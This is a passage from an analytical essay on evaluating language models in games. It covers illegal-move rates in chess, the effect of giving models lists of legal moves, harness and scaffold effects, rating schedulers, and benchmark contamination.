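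*MINDGAMES* proposes a rule of thumb for such cases. If more than about 30% of games contain an error, and games that end early typically do so less than halfway through their expected length, the ranking mostly measures how well agents survive other agents' failures. The thresholds are rough, but both figures are easy to calculate from any game logs.

### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

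The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them should be able to apply them in an unfamiliar one. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested whether language models can. They gave each model 1,500 positions in FEN, one at a time, and asked for the strongest move.

The positions came in three sets of 500. The familiar ones each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong human players. To create near-familiar positions, Pleiss and colleagues played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start and discarded any resulting position that was in the database. For the unfamiliar positions, they put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

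Illegal moves became far more common as the positions became stranger. The rates below are for two models that Pleiss and colleagues tested in March 2026 with the least reasoning each model's settings allowed.

| Model | Familiar | Near-familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

In tests in autumn 2025, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) each gave illegal answers in at least 70% of the unfamiliar positions. Across all three sets, the rate fell from 74.7% for GPT-3.5 to 41.5% for GPT-4o and 33.8% for GPT-5.

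The researchers counted unreadable answers as illegal moves. About 14.4% of Claude's answers were format errors, nearly half of its roughly 30% illegal-move rate. Only 0.47% of Gemini's were, so format errors can't explain why half of its answers in unfamiliar positions were illegal. Pleiss and colleagues also asked for each move in a second notation and found the same general pattern.

Forgetting earlier moves can't explain it either, since each prompt contained the complete position. The models either misread the position or failed to apply the rules to it. A string describing randomly placed pieces may be harder to read than one describing a common opening, and Pleiss and colleagues didn't test another way of displaying the board.

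The paper treats the rise in illegal moves as its strongest evidence that models depend on familiar patterns. I find this only partly persuasive, because legal moves may also be harder to find on the random boards.

The player to move may begin in check, for example, so that only moves that end the check are legal. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the three sets differ in more than familiarity and suggest a follow-up that matches positions by the number of pieces and legal moves.

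Models made considerably fewer illegal moves when they reasoned more. Pleiss and colleagues scored each answer by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and gave every illegal move the maximum of 1,000. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning averaged 299 in the unfamiliar positions, so at most 30% of its answers there could have been illegal, compared with at least 70% at minimal reasoning. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* shows a similar trend in complete games. Gemini 3 Flash's first-attempt legality rises from 92.4% at minimal reasoning to 94.6% at low, 97.9% at medium and 98.3% at high.

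### Models released since September 2026

The same leaderboard has first-attempt rates for several recent models, as of mid-November 2026. The prompt shows the board and the earlier moves but doesn't list the legal moves. The last column applies the clean-game formula to each rate, assuming independent errors and 40 moves.

| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Games | Legal on first attempt | Estimated chance of a clean game |
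|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 13 | 99.8% | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | October 2026 | 36 | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 61 | 99.5% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | September 2026 | 9 | 99.5% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | September 2026 | 4 | 98.7% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 11 | 98.2% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | September 2026 | 12 | 95.9% | 19% |

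These samples are too small for a ranking. If Claude Fable 5.2's 11 games averaged 40 moves, it made about eight illegal moves, and its true rate of legal moves could plausibly be from 96.5% to 99.2%. Its chance of playing a 40-move game without an illegal move would then be between 24% and 73%.

A high rate of legal moves isn't new and doesn't guarantee good chess. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from September 2023, played legal moves 99.6% of the time over 118 games, slightly more often than GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 made no illegal moves in four games at its high setting and lost all four. The random legal player is rated 400, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning played legal moves 91.9% of the time and is rated 201.

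Models sometimes give illegal moves even when they are shown a list of the legal ones. Chess Arena, a small public server where agents play each other, includes the list in every description of the position. It recorded 22.7 illegal moves per 100 for DeepSeek V4 Flash in a single game, which is what five errors in 22 moves would give, and none for Claude Sonnet 5 in six games. Such errors are hard to attribute to ignorance of the rules, so *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* treats them as a measure of how well a model follows instructions.

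### ChessBench's coherence score

ChessBench, a separate project from chessbenchllm, calculates a "coherence" score by multiplying the share of moves that are legal by the share of games without an illegal move. If 99% of a model's moves are legal and 80% of its games contain no illegal move, its coherence is 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79.

The formula and scores here come from *ChessBench* (2026), a critique on a York University website bylined Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Because the document is machine-written and its figures are second-hand, they are weaker evidence than the project's own leaderboard would be. According to the critique, in July 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 scored 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764.

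The coherence score depends mostly on the share of clean games, meaning those with no illegal moves. The share of legal moves is at least as high, unless clean games are unusually short, because illegal moves occur only in the other games. A coherence of 0.915 therefore means that between 91.5% and about 95.7% of games were clean. For Claude Fable 5's coherence of 0.764, the range is 76.4% to about 87.4%.

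The coherence score drops just as much when the model misapplies a rule as when it forgets a pawn, so the score can't distinguish between the two causes. The critique nevertheless calls coherence direct evidence that models fail to keep track of the board. It also assumes that anyone who has learned chess would score about 1.0, but gives no data on human players. People do make illegal moves, which is why the international chess federation has a rule for them.

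The two benchmarks also give very different results for GPT-5.5. Its coherence of 0.890 on ChessBench implies that at least 89% of its games had no illegal move. On chessbenchllm, its first-attempt legality ranges from 96.8% to 98.0% across four reasoning settings. At those rates, only 27% to 45% of 40-move games would have no illegal move if errors were independent. The benchmarks may differ in their prompts, reasoning settings or treatment of retries, or GPT-5.5's errors may cluster in a few games. Logs of every attempt would show which explanation is correct.

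## The same model with and without help on the rules

The effect of help with the rules is easier to see when one model plays the same game with and without it. GPT-5.5's scores on two different benchmarks can't isolate that effect, because the benchmarks differ in several ways. Several researchers ran same-game comparisons in 2025 and 2026, though mostly with models that are small or that newer ones have since replaced.

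### One position, one move

The simplest comparison comes from chess. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) asked language models for the best move in each of 1,000 positions, once with a list of the legal moves in the prompt and once without. (ChessArena is separate from Chess Arena, the small public server.) Both prompts gave the position in FEN and summarised how each piece moves. The researchers then used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to rank the legal moves, and counted how often each model picked one of the top three.

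| Model | Legal, with list | Legal, without | Top three, with list | Top three, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 82.5% | 32.7% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| Random legal player | 100% | – | 14.8% | – |

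The list of legal moves made the most difference to Qwen3-8B, the weakest model in the table, which gave a legal move about one time in ten without it and nearly always with it. But even with the list, its moves were no better than random picks from it, which would have included a top-three move 14.8% of the time. The list was more useful to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had some idea of what a good move looks like, but nearly a third of whose answers were illegal without the list. OpenAI's o3 hardly needed it.

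A list doesn't guarantee a legal answer. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, a small programming model, improved from 4.5% to only 59.3%.

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found top-three moves slightly more often without the list, even though more of their answers were illegal. Liu and colleagues suggest that a list can make a model less likely to reason. In one of their examples, Qwen3-235B immediately answered with a pawn move when it had the list. Without the list, it compared several candidates and chose a bishop move, which Liu and colleagues consider better. The usual move in that position is to recapture a pawn with the knight. The explanation is plausible for models that reason before only some answers, but it fits Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 less well because they reason before every answer. Each of the three differences is also only about 3 percentage points, which is less than two standard errors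 if the runs with and without the list were independent.

The researchers separately tested models on the rules by naming a square and asking for every legal move of the piece on it. Of the moves DeepSeek-R1 listed, 99.2% were legal, and it found 98.4% of the legal moves available. But when it had to choose a move without being given a list of legal ones, 17.5% of its choices were illegal. Unreadable answers probably weren't the cause, since all its answers were legal when it was given the list. DeepSeek-R1 could apparently work out how the pieces move but didn't always check the move it chose.

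Check may account for many such errors, because a move that is normal for a piece becomes illegal if it leaves the king under attack. On the randomly arranged boards that Pleiss and colleagues used, the player to move was in check 54% of the time, and each model made between 57% and 97% of its illegal moves in those positions. Even GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, which did best, gave an illegal answer in 21.9% of the positions with a check. Pleiss and colleagues didn't try giving the models a list of legal moves, but such a list would exclude every move that ignores a check, so the models wouldn't have to notice the check themselves.

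### Retries and unreadable answers in full games

Liu and colleagues also ran full games, in which a model could retry a failed move five times before it forfeited. They rated the players on a scale where the random legal player scored 1524. Removing the list lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating from 1819 to 1616, GPT-4.1's from 1686 to 1623 and DeepSeek-V3's from 1553 to 1482. The 95% intervals overlap for each pair, so no single drop is certain.

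DeepSeek-V3's small drop is surprising because the share of its attempts that were illegal rose from 0.5% to 40.8%. It could keep playing because it was allowed retries. If its attempts were independent, it would make six illegal attempts in a row only about once in 180 moves.

With a list of legal moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro's illegal moves fell from 9.2% of attempts to 0.5%, but many of its answers were still unreadable. The harness couldn't find a move in 38.5% of attempts without the list and 31.8% with it. Across all 1,218 games, 31.1% ended because a player ran out of attempts, and some of those players had been given the legal moves every time.

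In a "blindfold" version, models received only the moves played so far and had to work out the board. With a list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 scored 1699 blindfold and 1686 with the board in view, so seeing the board made no measurable difference. One reason may be that the list reveals much of the position. The entry "f3g5", for example, shows that the player has a piece on f3 that can move like a knight. When Liu and colleagues removed the list as well, GPT-4.1's blindfold rating fell to 1237, though over only eight games. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, fell from 1687 to 1276. A list can therefore reduce the state tracking a model has to do, as well as the rule checking, so a test that provides one isn't a valid measure of memory for the board.

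### When the model has to ask

In LLM CHESS, the December 2025 benchmark by Kolasani and colleagues, the model must call `get_current_board` to see the board and `get_legal_moves` to see the legal moves. It plays with `make_move`. It has three attempts at a valid command and may exchange at most ten messages with the harness per turn. If it uses up either allowance, it loses the game. A game that reaches 100 moves is a draw.

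The models played Black against a random legal player, usually for 30 games. Kolasani and colleagues scored them with this formula:

Win/Loss = ½ × (wins − losses) / games + ½

A draw therefore counts as half a win, and a model that wins as often as it loses scores 50%.

Many models lost by running out of attempts or messages, which the researchers call instruction-following errors. On average, these errors ended 71.9% of games for 29 non-reasoning models and 24.4% for 15 reasoning models. The averages leave out another 35 models that lost every game this way and so scored zero.

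These percentages are less informative about chess than they seem, because most of the mistakes were failures to operate the harness. Across 76 models, there were about 123 unrecognised commands and 75 illegal moves per 1,000 moves.

On its own, DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.3%, and 58% of its games ended in instruction-following errors. When DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini each proposed an answer and a GPT-4.1 model combined the proposals, the score rose to 62.9% and every game reached a natural end. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 30.4% alone and GPT-4.1 scored 43.8%, so DeepSeek-R1 was probably contributing chess ability that its errors had hidden when it played alone.

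The November 2024 version of GPT-4o had the opposite problem. It could follow the rules for 100 moves and made no instruction-following errors in 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, but it drew 27 of those games because it failed to checkmate.

### What happened when the list went away

Kolasani and colleagues then varied how they helped two reasoning models with the rules. The models were Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, both set to low reasoning. Each score comes from 30 games against the player that picks legal moves at random.

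| Help available | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: drawn board and legal moves on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Both always in the prompt, `make_move` the only command | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Standard, with previous moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| FEN board and legal moves on request | 63.3% | 95.0% |
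| FEN board, no legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |

In their main discussion, the researchers compare the last row with the first. In that comparison, losing access to the legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 61.7% to 36.7% but raised o4-mini's from 73.3% to 86.7%. The researchers suggest that some models may do better relying on their own reasoning.

However, the last row also uses FEN instead of the standard drawing, and FEN alone had raised o4-mini's score to 95.0%. The last two rows are the proper comparison, as acknowledged in the paper's appendix, and they show that both models did worse without the legal moves. Grok 3 Mini fell from 63.3% to 36.7%, and o4-mini from 95.0% to 86.7%.

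Thirty games is a small sample. If we assume the model wins each game independently with probability *p*, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/30), which is about 8.8 percentage points at 63.3%. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 12.4 points, so Grok 3 Mini's score fell by about 2.1 standard errors. The same method gives a fall of about 1.1 for o4-mini. The mismatched comparison gives 2.0 for Grok 3 Mini and 1.3 for o4-mini.

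Treating each game as a coin flip overstates the error, because a draw counts as half a win and so varies the score less than wins and losses do. In a larger set of 52 standard games, Grok 3 Mini drew about 79%, won 19% and lost 2%. With similar results, the standard error over 30 games would be about 4 points rather than 9. If its games with the FEN board were also similar, its fall would be about 2.8 standard errors. Grok 3 Mini very probably needed the legal moves, but the evidence for o4-mini is too weak to tell.

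The table also shows that having to request the list of legal moves can lower a model's score. With the list always in the prompt, o4-mini scored 20 points higher than in the standard setup, where it had to request the list. The improvement didn't come from avoiding forfeits, because o4-mini had none in 74 standard games. It may sometimes have played without requesting the list, or the extra exchanges may have interfered with its play. Either way, a comparison between "list on request" and "no list" changes both the information available to the model and the work needed to get it.

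### A new game, and a list that didn't help enough

To rule out knowledge from training, Lucca (2026), in *Legal Is Not Good*, tested small models on hexfolk, a strategy game he wrote in November 2026. Two players compete on an island of hexagonal tiles. Each begins with a capital city, one warrior and five stars, which are the game's money. Cities earn more stars, which players spend on soldiers, technologies and buildings. A player can take several actions in a turn before choosing "end turn". A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds.

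Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B each played in two ways. In the first, the model read the rules and the position and wrote out an action. In the second, it also saw a numbered list of the legal actions, and the software allowed it to return only one of those numbers. Both times, a rules engine enforced the rules and ended the model's turn if its action was illegal or unreadable.

Lucca wrote down three predictions before running the test games, and all three were wrong. He expected the models with the list to beat a random legal player, and the models without it to do about as well as that player and give invalid answers 10% to 50% of the time.

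| Model and type of answer | Invalid answers | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, written action | 98% | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choice from list | 0% | 5 | 37 | 8 |
| Ministral 3B, written action | 98% | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ministral 3B, choice from list | 0% | 1 | 47 | 2 |

The table shows results against the random legal player. With or without the list, the models also lost every game to a program that follows a few lines of fixed priorities.

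Many of the invalid answers broke the rule that a city can't train a new soldier while another unit occupies its tile. This error accounted for 75% of Llama's invalid answers and 43% of Ministral's. Lucca had noticed the problem in trial games and added the rule to the prompt, but the models kept breaking it. Removing the illegal option worked much better than telling a small model the rule.

The models that wrote their own actions lost so heavily partly because of the penalty for invalid answers. A model that gave invalid answers 98% of the time passed for nearly the whole game. Llama with the list beat Llama without it in 41 of 50 games, but as Lucca points out, this was because its opponent hardly did anything. If the engine had allowed a retry, as most chess harnesses do, the models without the list might have done better, though perhaps not by much with such a high error rate.

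### Why legal moves lost to random ones

The models with the list appear from the game logs to have lost mainly because they were too passive. The random legal player averaged 2.8 actions per turn before it happened to pick "end turn", while Llama averaged 0.9 and Ministral 0.4. Both models left their soldiers at home and their money unspent. Llama typically ended a turn with 20 stars and Ministral with 32, compared with 6 for the random player. Ending a turn early is always legal in hexfolk, so a legality check doesn't prevent it.

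Short turns can't be the whole explanation. Lucca also ran Qwen 2.5 7B on his own computer, and it took 2.7 actions per turn, nearly as many as the random player. It won 15 games, lost 20 and drew 15, so taking more actions didn't make it better than chance.

Another possible cause was the order of the list. "End turn" always came last, so a model that tended to pick the last item would pass too often. Lucca shuffled the options at every decision for Qwen and a local copy of Llama. He predicted that both would end their turns less often, but "end turn" rose from 27% to 47% of Qwen's actions against the random player, and from 38% to 40% of Llama's.

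Lucca concludes that the order of the options was not why the models lost. This is convincing for Qwen, whose wins fell from 30% to 22% when the options were shuffled, but less so for Llama, whose wins rose from 2 to 9 out of 50 and whose losses fell from 30 to 20. Lucca treats two results as different only if their 95% intervals don't overlap, which is a strict test. Compared directly, Llama's two win rates differ by about 2.3 standard errors. Even by Lucca's criterion, Llama was no longer clearly worse than the random player once the options were shuffled. Order may have been part of Llama's problem, and more games would settle it.

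Llama's choices depended on where an option appeared in the list. After the shuffle, it still picked the first option 62% of the time, compared with 22% for a player with no preference for position. In a shuffled list, the first option is no more likely than any other to be a good move. A test that forces the model to choose from a list of legal moves will record each of these choices as legal, even if the choice had nothing to do with the game.

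Choosing from a list of legal moves doesn't by itself make a player lose. Lucca tested two "decision models", which take a set of options and return a probability for each one instead of writing text. Google's Gemini-decision-1 beat the random player in 40 of 50 games, and Bespoke Labs' Nimble won all 50. Against the program with fixed priorities, Gemini-decision-1 lost all 50, while Nimble won 20 and lost 27. Both made only legal moves, as Llama and Ministral did with their lists, so legality doesn't reflect the large differences in skill among the four models.

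Lucca couldn't afford to test any frontier model. The language models in his study have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how a current leading model would play hexfolk, with or without a list.

### Valid moves without a plan

Stronger models have also done badly when given a list of valid moves. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 50 instances of the 8-puzzle. The player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid with one empty square to put the numbers in order, which takes at most 31 moves with perfect play.

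First, each model had to write out a complete solution in one answer. A program then applied the moves and stopped at the first invalid one. GPT-5 Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles with its best prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than one.

The models then had up to three more attempts at each puzzle they had failed, starting from the last valid position, much like a retry in chess. GPT-5 Thinking reached 68% with a prompt that described its mistake and gave the length of the shortest solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved to 18% without any feedback when it was given the last valid position as if it were a new puzzle.

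Finally, Schepanowski and Ling supplied a list of valid moves and asked for one move at a time. No model solved any puzzle. In every run, GPT-5 Thinking returned to a position it had already visited, which ended the run. GPT-5 mini usually avoided this but wandered until it reached the 50-move limit. On average, it made about 47 valid moves to get roughly 6 moves closer to the solution.

Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence that the models can't plan, even when they don't have to work out which moves are valid. But GPT-5 Thinking had already solved 15 of the same puzzles without the list, so it could evidently plan to some extent. The two versions also differed in how the model played. When GPT-5 Thinking wrote a full solution, it could work through the whole sequence before answering. In the version with the list, each request contained only the current position, the valid moves and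 the previous move, so the model lost any plan it had made and had no record of which positions it had visited.

The list of valid moves also saved the models very little work, because an 8-puzzle position has only two to four. A better test would provide the list and let the model keep notes, or ask for one move at a time in both conditions. Differences in memory handling can change results enormously, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

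Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, found a similar limit with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Earlier work had found that models' success collapses when the puzzle gets hard enough. Su and colleagues let a model make one move at a time and see the resulting position, but this did not delay the collapse. As the puzzles got harder, the model's choices resembled both the best moves and random moves less. It seemed to settle into one pattern at each level of difficulty, and it succeeded only when that pattern happened to be right.

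### Which failures enforcement removes

Giving a model a list of legal moves prevents most illegal moves, including those caused by losing track of a piece or missing a check. The list prevents unreadable answers only if the software forces the model to choose from it. Hexfolk did this, and two small models made 13,701 decisions with the list, none of them invalid. Allowing retries doesn't prevent illegal attempts, which still occurred in DeepSeek-V3's chess games.

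Neither kind of help prevents legal moves that are pointless or bad. Such moves are easier to see once illegal ones are removed, which is a good reason to use an engine when testing skill. But the test should also include, for comparison, a player that picks legal moves at random. Otherwise, Qwen3-8B's 96.2% legality in chess could be mistaken for skill.

How much a model gains from help with the rules depends on what was limiting its play. Like o3, the leading models of late 2026 probably have little to gain from a list of legal moves in ordinary chess, since most of those on the chessbenchllm leaderboard already make a legal move on at least 98% of first attempts. For models this strong, as for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in Chinese chess, removing the help may test reliability more than skill.

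## The argument for strict engines, premise by premise

The case for testing models with a strict engine, as in enforced play, has five premises:

1. An engine gives the exact truth about which moves are legal and who won, and nobody has to label anything.
2. Games end, and researchers can replay them from seeds and logs, so they can compare models fairly.
3. Without support, misread positions and illegal moves hide differences in strategy.
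4. Designers can write new games that no model has seen.
5. Legal play is a fair starting point for measuring skill.

Each premise is at least partly true, but together they support a narrower claim than the usual conclusion that a strict engine is the right way to test a language-model agent.

### Premise 1: exact answers without labels

Most tests need an answer key that somebody has to write. A rules engine computes the legal moves and the result from the position itself, so checking a million moves takes almost no work.

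Engines contain bugs, though, such as the one behind XiangqiBench's false reports about check. These mistakes are much easier to trace than a tired human referee's, because a program makes the same mistake every time. Once someone finds the bug, they can replay the logs and count the affected games, as Chai and colleagues did.

A harder objection to answer is that an engine enforces only the rules that someone has coded. In Codenames, a clue has to refer to the meaning of the words on the table, not to their spelling or position. A program can easily reject a clue that repeats one of the words, but it can't easily tell whether "seven" refers to a word's meaning or to its number of letters. Designers can avoid the problem by choosing games like chess, whose rules can be fully coded. But the premise then holds only for such games, and a lot of the work people want agents to do isn't like them.

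A rules engine is also exact only about legality and the result. It accepts any legal move, whether a brilliant sacrifice or a terrible blunder. To grade single moves, Liu and colleagues needed Stockfish, whose evaluations are very good estimates but not proofs.

### Premise 2: replays and fair comparisons

A seed is a number that fixes a game's random events, such as the shuffle of a deck. Anyone with the seed and a log of the moves can reproduce a game exactly, or deal the same cards to two other models.

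A fair comparison takes much more than that, as Plomecka, Yan and colleagues show in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026). Their framework, published in November, keeps the Kaggle Game Arena's rankings up to date as new models arrive. It covers 39 models and ten games, including chess, checkers, poker, dark hex, a bargaining game and a team word game like Codenames. For each release of the rankings, the researchers fix the versions of the games, models, prompts, parsers and scoring rules.

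They also have to account for the advantage of moving first. In Kaggle's data on dark hex, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. To offset this, the framework can play a pairing twice from the same seed, with the models swapping places.

Next, the researchers need to turn thousands of wins and losses into a ranking. They use a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player *i* a strength γ*ᵢ* and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* to

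γ*ᵢ* / (γ*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ*)

A player with strength 3 should beat a player with strength 1 in three games out of four. The researchers find the strengths that best match all the results, then convert them to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Poker supplied 29,932 of the results and chess only 8,838, so the researchers weight them to give each of the ten games equal influence.

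Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. By the formula, a 63-point lead means Carbon should score about 59% against Argon.

If every pair on the schedule had played its full allowance, this would have taken 384,200 games. Most of them would have been a waste of money, because nobody needs 40 chess games to find out that a very strong model beats a very weak one. The scheduler estimates its confidence *q* that it has two models in the right order, based on the gap between their strengths and the uncertainty in that gap. Once *q* passes 0.95, it cuts the planned number of games *T* to

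*T* × (1 − *x*³), where *x* = (*q* − 0.95) / 0.05

When confidence is 98%, *x* is 0.6 and the scheduler cuts a plan of 100 games to 78. At 99% confidence, it cuts the plan to 48. If later results lower the confidence, the scheduler adds games back.

The models played 147,015 games, a saving of 61.7%, at a cost of $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 95.6% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

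To check how much accuracy the shortcut lost, Plomecka and colleagues replayed an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games. The scheduler needed 1,462 of them on average and found the same top five in all 200 trials. Spreading the same number of games evenly found the top five in only 54.5% of trials. The scheduler ranked the second-placed model first in 77.5% of trials, but only 6.7 points separated the top two, so their order was unsettled even after the full tournament.

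The engines' results were exact, but the scheduler counted each two-against-two match as four separate results. This made its confidence too high, so it stopped too early in the two team-based games. The saving in the other eight games was 61.9%, so the error barely affects the headline figure.

Researchers can replay a recorded game, but they may not be able to reproduce how the model played it. If they run the same model again from the same position, it may choose a different move. The model may also not stay in the test for long. Six of the 39 models left the schedule in October 2026 as newer ones arrived, and 293 planned pairings never took place.

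A single rating can also hide poor results in individual games. Gemini 4 Carbon, first overall, came last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, where players take turns drawing lines to complete squares. It wrote more than twice as much per turn there as any other model, so it may have hit a limit on time or length. It may also just have played badly, and the rating doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

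Ratings also depend on the choice of opponents. In a simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model and let the scheduler place it again. The top three fell 61 to 71 points below their original ratings, mainly because the scheduler had matched them more often with close rivals. This drop is about as large as the gap between first and second place.

So the premise holds, as long as readers treat a rating as relative to a particular set of games, opponents and software.

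### Premise 3: seeing the board before judging the plan

A model that can't tell where the walls are will play a maze game badly, even if it plans well. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) provides the best evidence for this premise, having tested 13 models from 2024 and early 2025 on six video games: Super Mario Bros, Tetris, Candy Crush, the number puzzle 2048, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the courtroom story Ace Attorney.

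At first, the models that could read images played from screenshots alone. In 40% of cases, they did no better than random play. Some of these cases were ties at zero, because neither random play nor most of the models placed any boxes in Sokoban.

The researchers then added scaffolds, software that helps the model with part of the task. A perception module describes the screen in text, for example "Box at (2,3)", and for the grid games it reads the positions directly from the game's code. A memory module records recent positions and actions, along with written lessons from earlier mistakes. With both modules, 86.7% of the same models' results beat the random player.

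In *Lmgame Bench*, a conference presentation of the same project, Hu, Huo and colleagues attribute the poor unaided play to weak image understanding, slow responses and repeated mistakes. The two modules address image understanding and repeated mistakes. To deal with slow responses, the researchers paused Super Mario Bros until the model answered.

By switching the modules on separately, the researchers could see which kind of help mattered in two of the games.

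| Model and game | No help | Memory only | Board as text only | Both | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Sokoban | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sokoban | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, Sokoban | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, 2048 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 | 100.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2048 | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 | 100.4 |

Without the perception module, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o performed almost equally badly at Sokoban. Once they had the board in text, o4-mini could solve parts of the game, but GPT-4o still scored zero. Poor visual perception had therefore been hiding some of o4-mini's ability to plan.

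In 2048, the scaffolds brought the models' scores closer together. They lifted the weakest models from well below the random player to about the same level and hardly changed the strongest. Scores from models that could read images ranged from 45 to 128 without scaffolds and from 106 to 129 with them. *LMGAME-BENCH* presents its scaffolds as a way of separating models, which is true of Candy Crush, where the range grew from 17–177 to 106–647.

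These experiments are mostly about perception and memory. The chess forfeits that Kolasani and colleagues recorded are evidence that illegal moves can also outweigh strategy in deciding a game.

Even with support, a model can also fail to carry out a good plan. In Super Mario Bros, Hu and colleagues found that a model could correctly decide to jump over a pipe but couldn't work out how long to hold the jump.

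With all this help, the score measures the model and the harness together. In *LMGAME-BENCH*, OpenAI's o3 writes the lessons in the memory module for every model, so when GPT-4o improves at 2048 with that module, part of the improvement may come from o3.

Plomecka and colleagues' rankings show how large the effect of a harness can be. Between two releases, they switched eight models to an updated harness, and all eight gained, by 20.6 to 101.3 points. The 15 models whose harness they didn't change shifted by −27.0 to +19.2 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, enough to raise its expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 64%. Someone who saw only its two ratings might think Anthropic had released a better model.

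The best reply is to give every model the same harness and publish scores with and without it, as *LMGAME-BENCH* does. Plomecka and colleagues also treat a model with a new harness as a new entrant. This makes the comparison honest, but the same prompt or memory system may still suit one model better than another.

### Premise 4: games no model has seen

The worry that models remember test answers from training is well founded. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which are trained only to continue text, could reproduce complete test questions and their reference answers. Giving no credit for the leaked questions changed the models' ranking.

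Games can also leak into training data. In *LMGAME-BENCH*, models that could closely reproduce Ace Attorney's published script tended to do better at the game. Across six models, the correlation between resemblance to the script and game score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 after the researchers replaced the characters' names, reworded the story and told the models to reason from the evidence. *LMGAME-BENCH* says that the correlation disappeared, since 0.62 isn't statistically significant with six models. But 0.62 is still a sizeable correlation, and the sample is too small to show that memory had stopped mattering.

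A new game avoids the problem from the start. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) introduces TCG-Bench, which is built around a card game similar to Magic: The Gathering. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the other's to zero. Champions stay on the table and attack, spells work once, and tricks react to events. Anyone can inspect the engine, but the 30 cards used for the official scores are private. If they leak, the researchers can write new cards and keep the engine.

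The opponent is adjustable. For each legal move, it plays *k* random games through to the end and then chooses the move that led to the best results. A larger *k* makes it stronger, so the test can get harder as models improve. These are the average win rates for the 17 models, all of them old by late 2026:

| Random games per move (*k*) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
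| Average win rate | 35.8% | 24.3% | 13.1% | 10.7% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

Changing the opponent can also change the ranking. Grok 3 Mini had the highest win rate at *k* = 1, 53.4%, but its rate fell to 18.2% at *k* = 2, behind Qwen3-32B's 32.0%.

The prompt lists the available moves, and a program reads the answer in one of two ways. Strict parsing accepts only a legal move placed between two markers. Soft parsing searches the whole answer for the last legal move mentioned and tolerates small differences in wording. If the program finds no legal move, the engine plays a random one. Switching from strict to soft parsing raised Qwen3-235B's win rate from about 20% to 33% at *k* = 2, and Qwen3-30B's from about 5% to 15% at *k* = 10, so the strict scores depended heavily on formatting. However, soft parsing can pick a move that the model rejected, and Kaggle forbade a similar method for this reason.

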